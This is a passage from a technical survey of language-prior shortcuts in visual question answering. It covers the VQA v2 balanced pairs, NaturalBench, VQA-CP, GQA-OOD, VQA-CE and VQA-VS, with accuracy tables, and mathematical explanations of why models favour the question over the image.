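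### Why a question-only model still reaches 43%

When a question has different answers for two images, a question-only model must get at least one wrong (apart from partial credit), but it can still get the other right. Out of 100 original questions, about 22 have no second image, about 7 have the same answer for both images, and about 71 have different answers, which makes 178 image-question pairs. Someone who knew the answers to every question, but never saw which image it came with, could get 22 + 14 + 71 = 107 of these pairs right, or about 60%.

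A score of 43.01% is well within what the dataset's construction allows and far above the 24.04% earned by answering "yes" to everything. The scoring rule raises scores because one answer can earn credit for both images when annotators disagree. On a separate test set, Goyal and colleagues' question-only model scored 67.01% on yes/no questions, 31.55% on number questions and 27.37% on the rest.

Balancing pairs also doesn't make all answers equally common. If a "how many" question has the answer "2" for one image, a worker is more likely to find a second image with one or three of the objects than with eleven. Small numbers therefore remain good guesses. A model that learns the answer frequencies still benefits, because they are the same in VQA v2's training and test data.

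Later work has used a stricter subset of the validation set called Balanced Pairs. According to *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (2018), it contains only questions whose two images have different answers, with both answers given full marks by the annotators.

### Paired photographs for pretrained models

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the paired design to VLMs. It starts with pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, confuses with each other. ChatGPT then writes questions with different answers for the two photographs, and people check them. Each test item has two photographs and two questions, and each question has two possible answers. Without images, GPT-3.5 does no better than chance, even after training on half of the benchmark's questions and answers.

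The table gives accuracy on single answers and on questions the model must answer correctly for both photographs. The last column is the square of the single-answer accuracy, which would equal the paired score if mistakes on the two photographs were independent.

| | Single answers right | Right about both photographs | Expected if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
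| o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, scores about eight points below the independent figure, which indicates a strong tendency to repeat answers. o3, a 2025 model, falls short by 0.7 points, close to the shortfall for people. The comparison probably understates the tendency, because if some pairs are harder than others, correct answers will cluster in the easier ones and raise a model's paired score. Even so, o3's remaining gap with human performance seems to come more from ordinary mistakes than from a tendency to repeat answers. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the scores don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

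A model can repeat its answer across two photographs even when the photographs affect the probabilities behind it. *NaturalBench* tests for this by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the two possible answers, and moving the threshold between them so that the model has to answer differently for each photograph. LLaVA-1.5's paired score rises from 38.6% to 86.2%, and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 94.0%. Part of the rise is automatic, since chance is 50% when the answers must differ. But 86.2% is far above chance, so the photograph usually shifted LLaVA-1.5's probabilities in the right direction, even when the shift was too small to change its answer.

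When a model gives the same answer for different images, the cause isn't always a language prior in the sense of $P(A\mid Q)$. Many of these models favor "Yes" or option "B" in general, and a preference for the letter B has little to do with the content of a particular question.

The order of the question and image also affects scores. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL on NaturalBench with the question placed either before or after the image. Putting the question after the image raised the share of items with all four answers right by 8.1 points, although the content was the same. Showing the image a second time brought the total gain to 10.4 points. A low paired score can therefore reflect how a model processes its input, as well as what it expects the answer to be.

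Newer benchmarks such as *VisualFLIP* (2026) return to the clip-art method and edit the image itself so that the right answer flips.

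## Test sets whose answers contradict the training data

Besides changing the image, researchers can make the answer frequencies differ between the training and test data. If the usual answer to "What sport is this?" is "tennis" in the training data but something else in the test data, a model that guesses from the question's wording will usually be wrong.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged VQA v1 and VQA v2 in this way, without adding photographs, questions or answers. They called the results VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2, where CP stands for "changing priors".

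### How the VQA-CP splits work

The procedure has five steps:

1. Merge the original training and validation questions. (The answers to the original test questions aren't public, so those questions are of no use here.)
2. Group the questions by question type and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes in the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white". If the dog is black, its question goes in a different group.
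3. Take the groups one at a time. Put the current group in the test set unless it is already in the training set.
4. List the words from the test groups' question types and answers that no training group contains yet. Among the unassigned groups, find the one that covers most of these words and put it in the training set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test set holds about a third of the data, then put all remaining groups in the training set.

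Each group goes entirely into the training set or the test set, so no combination of question type and correct answer occurs in both. Step 4 limits how many words and answers in the test set are missing from the training set. In VQA-CP v2, about 99% of the distinct words in the test questions, excluding words such as "is" and "the", also occur in the training questions. The 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers.

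Suppose the group for "what sport is" and "baseball" comes up early and goes in the test set. The training set now needs to cover the words "what", "sport", "is" and "baseball". The group for "what sport is" and "tennis" contains three of the four, so it is a strong candidate for the training set. "Baseball" remains uncovered until the training set gains a group with that answer but a different question type, such as "what is the".

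In VQA-CP v2, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set. A model trained on this split can learn what baseball looks like from other questions, but "baseball" is never the correct answer to a "what sport" question in its training data.

VQA-CP v2 takes its photographs from the roughly 123,000 in VQA v2's training and validation data. About 121,000 appear in its training set and 98,000 in its test set, so at least 96,000 must appear in both, with different questions. Its training set is also about as large as VQA v2's, with roughly 438,000 questions compared with 444,000. Unfamiliar photographs and a shortage of training data are therefore unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy.

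### How far the scores fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model on the ordinary VQA v2 split, then repeated this on VQA-CP v2. The last three columns break down the VQA-CP score by answer type.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer per question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 | 19.36 | 11.70 | 2.39 |
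| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 | 35.09 | 11.63 | 7.11 |
| LSTM with the image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 | 34.25 | 11.39 | 14.41 |
| Module network | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 | 38.94 | 11.92 | 25.72 |
| Stacked attention | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
| Bilinear pooling | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 | 41.01 | 11.96 | 40.57 |

The method in the top row scores 8.76%, even though its answer is never the correct one for that question type in the test. It scores above zero because annotators disagree and the scoring rule gives partial credit.

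All four models that received the image scored below chance (50%) on yes/no questions, although they had scored between 69% and 78% on the ordinary split. "Is there a" questions in VQA-CP v1 show how this can happen. Their usual answer in training is "no", but the correct answer in the test is "yes". A model can get almost all of these training questions right by always answering "no", so training does little to make it use the image.

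The image made no visible difference on number questions. All four models that received it scored between 11% and 12%, as did the question-only model.

The designs differ most on the remaining questions. Bilinear pooling's accuracy on these fell from 51.76% to 40.57%, while that of the LSTM with the image fell from 39.85% to 14.41%. Bilinear pooling's overall lead over the question-only model grew from 16.7 to 20.4 points, while the LSTM's lead shrank from 8.6 to 3.8. Some of what bilinear pooling had learned about images evidently remained useful when the answer frequencies changed. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that stronger visual processing, such as attention, helps explain why the other models lost less than the LSTM.

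The rankings changed too. Stacked attention was slightly ahead of the module network on VQA v2 but 2.5 points behind it on VQA-CP v2, and the same reversal occurred with VQA v1. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because stacked attention's score varied by more than 2.5 points between splits, and the module network has a score on only one of them. Agrawal and colleagues had made three more splits with different random seeds to check that their results didn't depend on one particular split. They retested stacked attention alongside GVQA, a model they had designed to rely less on the prior, and stacked attention's score ranged from 22.69% to 26.07% across the four splits.

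The module network's drop in accuracy is surprising because its design should tie the answer closely to the image. But it also has an LSTM that processes the question separately and contributes to the answer. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that this LSTM learned the language prior, but they didn't test a version without it, so this remains a reasonable guess. Tying answers to the image doesn't help much if the model can also get them from the question alone.

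### Is the test fair?

VQA-CP is a very demanding test. Let $t$ be a question type and $a$ the correct answer to a test question of that type. Because of how the groups were assigned, $P_{\text{train}}(a\mid t)$ is zero, apart from disagreement among annotators. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a\mid t,I)\;\propto\;P(I\mid a,t)\,P_{\text{train}}(a\mid t)=0$$

however clearly the image $I$ shows the answer. A system that learned these frequencies perfectly, and combined them with the image in the textbook way, would get almost everything wrong. Real models do better partly because they read the whole question and carry over some of what they learned from other question types.

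Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model that answers for the right reasons should recognize black in a test image, even if "white" was the most common color in training. This is a fair demand for a system meant to work on any photograph. But VQA-CP's training data is more lopsided than that of VQA v2, which includes both "tennis" and "baseball" as answers to "what sport" questions. The low scores are strong evidence that these designs pick up a regularity in the training answers and apply it even when the image contradicts it, but they don't measure how often the same designs would do so after training on VQA v2.

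### UpDn and LXMERT

Two later models, UpDn and LXMERT, became standard baselines on VQA-CP. UpDn ("bottom-up and top-down attention") detects objects in the image and weights them according to the question. LXMERT is the pretrained transformer with three encoders. Si, Lin and colleagues (2021) list scores for both models in *Check It Again*, and Guo, Nie and colleagues (2022) reran both for *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction*. The last three columns again refer to VQA-CP v2.

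| Model | Reported by | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | Si and colleagues | 63.48 | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| UpDn | Guo and colleagues | 61.27 | 40.79 | 49.78 | 14.07 | 43.42 |
| LXMERT | Si and colleagues | 74.16 | 46.23 | 42.84 | 18.91 | 55.51 |
| LXMERT | Guo and colleagues | 73.06 | 51.78 | 46.70 | 27.14 | 61.20 |

Both models still lost between 20 and 28 points. LXMERT answered 88% to 89% of yes/no questions correctly on the ordinary split but less than 50% on VQA-CP, so neither pretraining nor better image features solved the problem for these questions. Its accuracy on the "other" questions fell much less, from 65.78% to 61.20% in Guo and colleagues' results.

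The two LXMERT scores differ by about one point on VQA v2 but by more than five on VQA-CP v2, so small differences between VQA-CP results from different papers mean little. One likely source of inconsistency is that VQA-CP has no validation set. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers often choose their models' settings using the test questions instead.

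### Why pretraining undermines the test

VQA-CP can only work if the experimenter controls what the model learns about questions and answers. In 2017, this was mostly the case, because models learned to answer questions from the VQA-CP training set. A pretrained model may already have seen the combinations of question and answer missing from that set. If its pretraining data include VQA v2, they include many sports questions with the answer "baseball", some of which may be in the VQA-CP test set. Even without VQA v2, it can learn from other text and images that "baseball" is a common answer to "What sport is this?"

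This concern already affects LXMERT. Kervadec and colleagues say it was pretrained on roughly nine million question-image pairs. Unless the VQA-CP test questions were left out of that data, its scores are hard to compare with those of a model trained from scratch. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène et al., 2021) omits ViLBERT, another pretrained transformer, from its VQA-CP results because of the model's pretraining data.

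*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a small VLM from Google, before and after further training on the ordinary VQA v2 data. Its score rose from 54.42% to 86.29% on the VQA v2 validation set and from 54.29% to 86.21% on the VQA-CP test. The two scores were within 0.2 points of each other both times, whereas UpDn and LXMERT had shown a gap of more than 20 points.

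PaliGemma could still have a language prior despite this result. The VQA-CP test comes from VQA v2's merged training and validation data, about two thirds of which is training data. If the test drew evenly from both parts, PaliGemma trained on around 148,000 of the test's 220,000 questions, with the answers. Memorization probably isn't the main explanation for its score, because the model did no better on these questions than on the validation set. More importantly, its training data contained both "tennis" and "baseball" as answers to "what sport" questions, so the priors hadn't changed between training and test, and the VQA-CP test was just another sample of VQA v2 questions.

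A proper VQA-CP result for a VLM would require training it only on the VQA-CP training set, after pretraining that reveals nothing about the test answers. This is hard to guarantee for a model pretrained on a large part of the web. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that with so much pretraining data, it is hard to define which questions fall outside what a model has been trained on.

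One study trained ViLBERT and a similar model, ALBEF, on one VQA dataset and tested them on another. Accuracy dropped in every combination, but many of the models could only choose from a fixed list of common training answers. The list from VQA v2 allows a score of at most 43.6% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs. Accuracy still dropped noticeably on questions whose answers were on the list. However, the photographs and style of question had also changed, so the drop isn't a measure of the language prior.

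### Rare answers in GQA-OOD

Another way to test for a language prior is to leave the training data unchanged and evaluate models separately on questions with unusual answers. Kervadec and colleagues did this in GQA-OOD (short for "out of distribution"), which is based on GQA, a set of about 1.7 million questions generated by a program from detailed annotations of photographs. They worried that the reversed frequencies in VQA-CP don't resemble anything in the real world, and that some methods had begun to exploit the reversal.

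GQA groups its questions more finely than VQA-CP does. It uses both the type of question and the subject, so questions about the color of roses and the color of violets are in different groups. Red is a common answer for roses but a rare one for violets.

Kervadec and colleagues kept the groups in which some answers are much more common than others. To find these, they calculated the entropy of the answers in each group and divided it by the highest value possible for that number of answers:

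$$\bar e=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i}{\log d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of different answers in the group and $p_i$ is the share of questions with answer $i$. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common. They kept groups that scored below 0.9 and called an answer rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average for answers in its group.

For example, suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, with the answers "red" (60), "white" (20), "pink" (15) and "blue" (5). Its normalized entropy is about 0.77, so it stays in the test. The average answer occurs 25 times, so the threshold is 30. "Red" counts as common and the other three as rare, even though "white" answers a fifth of the questions.

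The table shows accuracy on the 1,733 test questions with common answers and the 1,063 with rare ones. MCAN is a transformer without large-scale pretraining, BAN combines attention with bilinear pooling, and MMN is a later kind of module network.

| Model | Common answers | Rare answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (LSTM) | 34.8 | 24.0 | 10.8 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 | 6.9 |
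| BAN | 51.9 | 47.2 | 4.7 |
| MMN | 55.5 | 48.0 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 | 7.9 |

All the models do worse on rare answers, but their scores drop far less than they do on VQA-CP. This is partly because the models have seen the rare answers in training, though less often. They also trained on a version of GQA whose creators had already evened out the distribution of answers. Differences between models are harder to interpret. LXMERT and MMN both score 59.6% on GQA as a whole, and LXMERT's lead of 1.8 points on rare answers amounts to about 19 questions.

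Accuracy drops further with a stricter definition of "rare", and on the rarest answers it is about 30 points below the models' overall accuracy. The type of mistake also fits a language prior. At the usual threshold, LXMERT gives a common answer in place of a rare correct one on 25% of questions. This share rises to 42% as the threshold tightens to 0.3 times the average.

To check that their measure responds to skewed training data, Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn once on the smoothed version of GQA and once on samples of the original, more skewed version. Overall accuracy was only slightly lower with the original data than with the smoothed data (59.8% versus 60.7%), but accuracy on the rarest answers was much lower (18.3% versus 24.6%).

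They also tested a model that received a correct list of the objects in each photograph instead of the photograph. Its accuracy barely changed as the answers became rarer. This suggests that a model's reliance on common answers depends a good deal on how well it recognizes what is in the image. If it can't distinguish a pink rose from a red one, "red" is a sensible guess and will be wrong mainly when the answer is rare. A low score on rare answers could therefore come from poor vision combined with a reasonable prior, rather than from ignoring the image.

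GQA-OOD is also limited because a program generated its questions. They have a simpler style and a smaller vocabulary than questions written by people, and GQA's answers cover only 70% of those in VQA v2.

### Combinations of words and objects in VQA-CE

A model can use the image and still take a shortcut. If the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, "tennis" is nearly always right. But in one VQA v2 photograph with a racket, the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the answer is "soccer". A model that has learned to associate rackets with tennis will get this wrong, even though it detected the racket.

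Neither VQA-CP nor GQA-OOD targets such combinations. Dancette and colleagues built VQA-CE (short for "counterexamples") to do so. They began by searching the VQA v2 training data for simple rules:

1. They described each example as a set of items: the words in its question, the objects that a detector found in the photograph, and the answer.
2. A program found sets of items that often occur together, in at least about eight training examples.
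3. Each set that included an answer became a rule. For instance, "what", "sport" and a racket in the photograph predict "tennis".
4. They dropped rules that were right less than 30% of the time. If two rules had the same conditions but different answers, they kept the more accurate one. They also dropped a rule if a simpler one with the same answer was more accurate.

The search produced about 1.12 million rules from around 413,000 examples. Roughly 90% combine words with objects, and about 50,000 use words alone. The rule about rackets matched 667 training examples and was right for 98% of them. A words-only rule predicts "white" whenever the question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow". It was right for 96% of the 92 validation examples it matched, but it fails on a question about the color of a pink snow suit.

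Dancette and colleagues then divided the VQA v2 validation set into three groups. The counterexamples are the 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions are "easy", meaning that at least one matching rule is right, and the remaining 3,375 match no rule. Researchers can test any model trained on the ordinary VQA v2 training data this way, without retraining it.

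The "rules alone" row in the table is for a simple program that takes a weighted vote of the matching rules, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. BLOCK is a model that uses detected objects with a form of bilinear pooling.

| Model | All questions | Counterexamples | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 |
| Question only | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 |
| Stacked attention | 55.61 | 26.64 | 68.45 |
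| UpDn | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |

The rules score nearly as well overall as the question-only model, though they ignore word order and object positions. On the VQA-CP v2 test, they score about 22.5%, compared with 15.95% for the question-only model. This indicates that some combinations of words and objects still work as shortcuts in VQA-CP.

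All four models that use the image score about 29 to 31 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. BLOCK scores slightly higher than UpDn on the full validation set but a point lower on the counterexamples, so its advantage comes from the easy questions.

The 30-point drop cannot all be attributed to shortcuts, because the counterexamples contain a different mix of questions. A question counts as easy if any matching rule gives the correct answer. When one matching rule predicts "yes" and another predicts "no", a yes/no question is easy whatever its answer. Most yes/no questions are therefore easy, while most questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" are counterexamples. These need a wider vocabulary and would probably be harder even for a model that had learned no shortcuts.

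PaliGemma's results support this caution. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it scored 54.42% on the VQA v2 validation set and 30.68% on the counterexamples before it was trained on VQA v2, the dataset from which the rules come. After that training, it scored 86.29% and 71.73%, which reduced the gap from 23.7 points to 14.6. If the gap mainly measured shortcuts learned from VQA v2, the training should have widened it. PaliGemma may have learned similar shortcuts in pretraining, but much of the original gap probably exists because the counterexamples are harder questions. VQA-CE can still be used for a model trained on VQA v2, as long as the model's pretraining didn't include the validation questions.

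Dancette and colleagues also looked for individual rules that models seem to follow. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the detector finds a skateboard. It matches 31 validation examples and is right for 27. UpDn and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" for all 31, including the four where this was wrong. The question-only model never gave that answer and mostly answered "baseball".

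Agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence than a low average score, but it has two weaknesses. First, among more than a million candidate rules, some would match a model's answers perfectly by chance. Second, some counterexamples come from object detector errors, such as a scooter labeled as a skateboard. UpDn and ViLBERT also use an object detector, so they might make the same error without following the rule. Dancette and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that only a minority were ambiguous or had the wrong label. When they repeated the main test with human labels for the objects, the results were similar.

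### Nine kinds of shortcut in VQA-VS

In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) combined the idea of rare answers with a longer list of shortcuts. They built their dataset, VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts"), by merging the VQA v2 training and validation data and dividing them at random into training (70%), validation (5%) and test (25%) sets. Models have to train on this new split, but its answers are as skewed as the original's.

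Each question receives nine labels, one for each kind of shortcut. The simplest three are the question type, the most informative word in the rest of the question, and the most informative object in the photograph. For "What color is the banana?", the question type is "what color" and the most informative word is "banana". The other six are pairs of words, pairs of objects, and combinations of the simplest three.

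To choose the key word, Si and colleagues measured how strongly each word $w$ in the question is associated with the correct answer $a$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(w,a)=\log\frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K}$$

Here $K$ is the total number of questions, and $f$ is the number in which a word, an answer, or both occur. For example, if "banana" occurs in 1,000 of 100,000 questions and the answer "yellow" in 2,000, they would occur together about 20 times if they were unrelated. If they occur together 400 times, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. The word with the highest value becomes the key word.

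For each kind of shortcut, Si and colleagues grouped the test questions by label and selected those with rare answers, using the same thresholds as GQA-OOD. This gave nine overlapping test sets. The table shows results on four of them and on the full test set. S-MRL is a simpler model with no mechanism to keep it from relying on shortcuts.

| Model | Full test | Rare for the question type | Rare for the key word | Rare for the key object | Rare for all three combined |
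|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 62.03 | 27.33 | 39.80 | 27.74 | 55.47 |
| UpDn | 65.20 | 32.43 | 45.10 | 33.39 | 56.92 |
| BAN | 66.32 | 33.75 | 46.64 | 34.56 | 59.77 |
| LXMERT | 72.21 | 36.46 | 51.95 | 37.69 | 67.44 |

LXMERT has the highest score in every column, but it loses almost 36 points when the answer is rare for the question type. The drop is only about five points when the answer is rare for the exact combination of question type, key word and key object, probably in part because such combinations are too specific for a model to learn much from. The training set's 461,000 questions cover about 184,000 of these combinations, or 2.5 questions each, but only 65 question types. Si and colleagues found more generally that the more uneven the training answers were for a kind of shortcut, the worse the models did on the matching test.

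The drop for key objects may come from a purely visual shortcut, but the test sets overlap too much to be sure. About half of the questions in the key-object set are also in the question-type set. There are also only 81 kinds of key object, many of them very common. An answer that is rare among photographs with a person in them is likely to be rare in general, and models have few chances to learn rare answers. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the different shortcuts.

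Their most direct evidence comes from training UpDn on different mixtures of common-answer and rare-answer questions while keeping the total number constant. As the share with common answers rose, accuracy on rare answers dropped substantially for every kind of shortcut. Accuracy on common answers rose quickly, then leveled off once they made up about 30% of the training data. Part of the drop on rare answers is ordinary learning, since a model that sees fewer examples of them will know less about them. Even so, most of the common-answer questions beyond that 30% did little to improve accuracy on common answers, and they replaced examples that would have improved accuracy on rare ones.

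## Why different architectures learn the same prior

Models of very different design still share a training objective, which is usually cross-entropy. For each example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If $P$ is the true distribution in the training data and $p$ is the model's, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(A\mid Q,I)\right]=H(A\mid Q,I)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid Q,I)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid Q,I)\big)\right]$$

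The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known, and no model can reduce it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero only when they match, so training pushes every sufficiently flexible model toward $P(A\mid Q,I)$, whatever its design. By Bayes' rule, the language prior $P(A\mid Q)$ is a factor in that target.

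In practice, a model's image network passes on only some features $V$ of an image, so the best possible prediction is $P(A\mid Q,V)$. The less $V$ reveals about the answer, the closer this prediction is to $P(A\mid Q)$. Two models that extract little useful information from images should therefore make similar guesses, even if they have little else in common.

### A worked example

Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 80% of the questions of one type. The model also gets a visual cue, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer that is. When the cue points to "no", the two possibilities have these weights:

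- "no" is right and the cue is correct: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- "yes" is right and the cue is wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

"Yes" is the better guess whichever answer the cue points to, so the best strategy is to answer "yes" every time. This gives 80% accuracy, or 20% if the answer frequencies flip.

If the cue is right 90% of the time, the weights become 0.18 for "no" and 0.08 for "yes". Now the best strategy is to follow the cue, and accuracy is 90% both before and after the flip. More generally, if "yes" has frequency $\pi$ and the cue has reliability $v$, following a cue that points to "no" is better when

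$$(1-\pi)\,v>\pi\,(1-v),\quad\text{that is, when } v>\pi$$

| Reliability of the cue | Best strategy | Accuracy with 80% "yes" | Accuracy with 20% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | always "yes" | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | always "yes" | 80% | 20% |
| 79% | always "yes" | 80% | 20% |
| 81% | follow the cue | 81% | 81% |
| 90% | follow the cue | 90% | 90% |

The models in the first three rows differ clearly in visual ability, yet they get identical scores and lose the same 60 points. Real datasets contain many question types with different amounts of skew, which would smooth out the jump between 79% and 81%. Still, the example helps explain how the scores of four models, one of them given no image, could fall by almost equal amounts on balanced data.

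A model that always answers "yes" may still be using the image. With the 70% cue, the probability of "yes" is 90% when the cue points to "yes" and 63% when it points to "no", so the image has a substantial effect on the probability but doesn't change the answer.

The example assumes the cue's reliability is given, whereas a real model has to learn how to use the image. People do far better with the same photographs, so the photographs must contain much of the visual information that models fail to use. The objective alone doesn't explain why training leaves a model's vision weak enough for the prior to outweigh it.

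### Why models learn from the question first

One possible reason is that learning the prior removes some of the error that would otherwise teach the model to use the image. The simplest version of the worked example has two adjustable numbers: $b$, which represents the prior, and $w$, which represents the visual cue. Let $c$ be +1 when the cue points to "yes" and −1 when it points to "no". The probability of "yes" is

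$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wc)}}$$

Gradient descent changes $w$ in proportion to the average of $(y-p)\,c$, where $y$ is 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The table shows this average for a 70% cue before training and after the model has learned the prior but not yet the cue. The last column shows how much the cue can eventually reduce the loss.

| Share of "yes" answers | Push on $w$ at the start | Push on $w$ after learning the prior | Reduction in loss from the cue (bits) |
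|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.119 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.128 | 0.077 |
| 98% | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The bottom row matches the "Is there a clock" questions in VQA v1. For these questions, learning the prior removes over 90% of the push to use the image, but the best final value of $w$ is about 0.85, as in every other row. In this simple model, skewed answers slow visual learning without changing where it ends, so the delay matters only if training stops too early.

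None of this shows that the model must learn the prior first, but VQA makes that likely. The same few opening words recur in thousands of training questions, whereas an image is of little use without the question. A red patch helps only if the model knows that the question is about the color of that object. Terao, Tamaki and colleagues (2020), in *Which visual questions are difficult to answer?*, trained versions of one VQA v2 model with the question features or image features set to zero:

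| Input | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 24.65 | 64.21 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Question only | 44.83 | 68.48 | 32.05 | 30.21 |
| Both | 67.47 | 84.52 | 47.55 | 59.78 |

The image-only model does about as well as always answering "yes." A model therefore has little to gain from the image until it has learned something from the question.

The behavior study by Agrawal and colleagues also suggests that models rely on a question's opening words. Removing question words such as "what" changed most of the models' answers, more than removing any other part of speech did. On yes/no questions, the co-attention model was about as accurate with only the first few words as with the whole question. These models were fully trained and still had the image, so the results are consistent with the proposed order of learning but don't show it directly.

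### How long the delay can last

The delay can be much longer in networks with several layers. Linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, are simple enough that we can calculate the delay exactly. Suppose the question and the image each pass through two weights of their own before the network adds the results. The update to each weight is proportional to the other weight in its branch, so a branch that starts with small weights learns slowly at first and then speeds up.

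Let $c_Q$ and $c_I$ be the covariances of the question and image signals with the answer, and let $c_Q$ be the larger. Let $c'_I$ be the image's covariance with the error that remains once the network has fitted the question. If all the weights start equally small, the times needed to learn the two branches have the ratio

$$\frac{t_I}{t_Q}\approx 1+\frac{c_Q-c_I}{c'_I}$$

When two uncorrelated signals each have variance 1, with $c_Q$ = 0.6 and $c_I$ = 0.4, $c'_I$ is also 0.4 and the image branch takes 1.5 times as long to learn as the question branch. If the signals have a correlation of 0.5, $c'_I$ falls to 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, and the image branch takes three times as long. Visual priming bias creates such a correlation between questions and images, so it may slow visual learning as well as skew the answers.

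The later a linear network combines its inputs, the longer it relies on only one of them. If it combines them in the first layer, both inputs share the later weights, so learning from the question also speeds up learning from the image. Many VQA models process the question and image separately before combining them, which makes a delay in learning from the second input more likely.

If a network has enough parameters to fit all its training answers from one input, the delay in learning from the other can become permanent because no error remains to drive further learning. This is unlikely to happen completely on VQA v2, which pairs images that give the same question different answers, so no network can fit both answers from the question alone. The results for linear networks carry over to nonlinear ones only in certain settings.

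### Greedy learning and modality competition

*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar explanation for larger, nonlinear networks. It assumes that both inputs help predict the answer, that one usually predicts it better, and that the network learns from them at different speeds. Its "greedy learner" hypothesis is that the network comes to rely on the input it learns from faster and then fails to learn properly from the other.

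They tested networks that have a branch for each input and connections between the branches. After training, they replaced the information arriving from the other branch with its average over the training data. They call the resulting relative drop in accuracy the conditional utilization rate:

$$u(m_1\mid m_0)=\frac{A(f_0)-A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

Here $A(f_0)$ is the accuracy of the branch for input $m_0$ when it also receives information from $m_1$, and $A(f_0')$ is its accuracy without it. In a network that recognized hand gestures from color and depth video, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for color, so adding color information to the depth branch barely changed that branch's accuracy.

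Wu and colleagues trained dozens of networks for each of three tasks, with different learning rates and starting weights. When both inputs were identical, each copy had the higher utilization rate equally often, and the difference between the rates averaged about zero. When the inputs differed, one consistently had the higher rate, which random starting weights can't explain. The average difference was about 0.3 for recognizing digits, 0.1 for 3D objects and 0.4 for hand gestures.

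The digit task most resembles learning a language prior. Each training example has a gray image of a digit and a colored one, and the color strongly predicts which digit it is. In the test data, this association is weak. A network trained on only the gray images scored 99.14%, but one trained on both scored 45.26%. When Wu and colleagues adjusted training to speed up learning from the neglected input, the score rose to 91.01%. The network could therefore learn to use the shapes, but the original training hadn't taught it to use them well.

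On the other two tasks, ordinary joint training scored slightly higher than training on the best single input alone (90.09% against 89.34% for 3D objects, and 79.81% against 77.59% for gestures). An imbalance between inputs doesn't always do much harm when the training and test data are similar.

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin et al., 2022) proves a related result for a simplified classification task. Each example has two inputs, each a mixture of features associated with different classes, plus noise. Usually the correct class's feature is strongest, but with a small probability $\mu_r$, other features in input $r$ outweigh it. The network passes each input through its own single-layer encoder and adds the outputs. It is trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss.

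A network trained on input $r$ alone fits all its training examples and has a test error of about $\mu_r$. It fails mainly when the input doesn't contain enough information. A network trained on both inputs also fits the training examples, but for each class, only one of its encoders learns the relevant feature.

The reason is that whichever encoder starts out slightly better aligned with its feature improves faster. The rate of improvement rises steeply with the alignment, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. Once the leading encoder accounts for the training answers, too little error remains for the other to catch up. If $p_r$ is the probability that input $r$ wins, the test error of the joint network is close to

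$$p_1\mu_1+p_2\mu_2$$

For example, if two inputs have error rates of 2% and 10% when used alone, and the better one determines the answer 80% of the time, the joint error is 3.6%, which is higher than the 2% from the better input alone.

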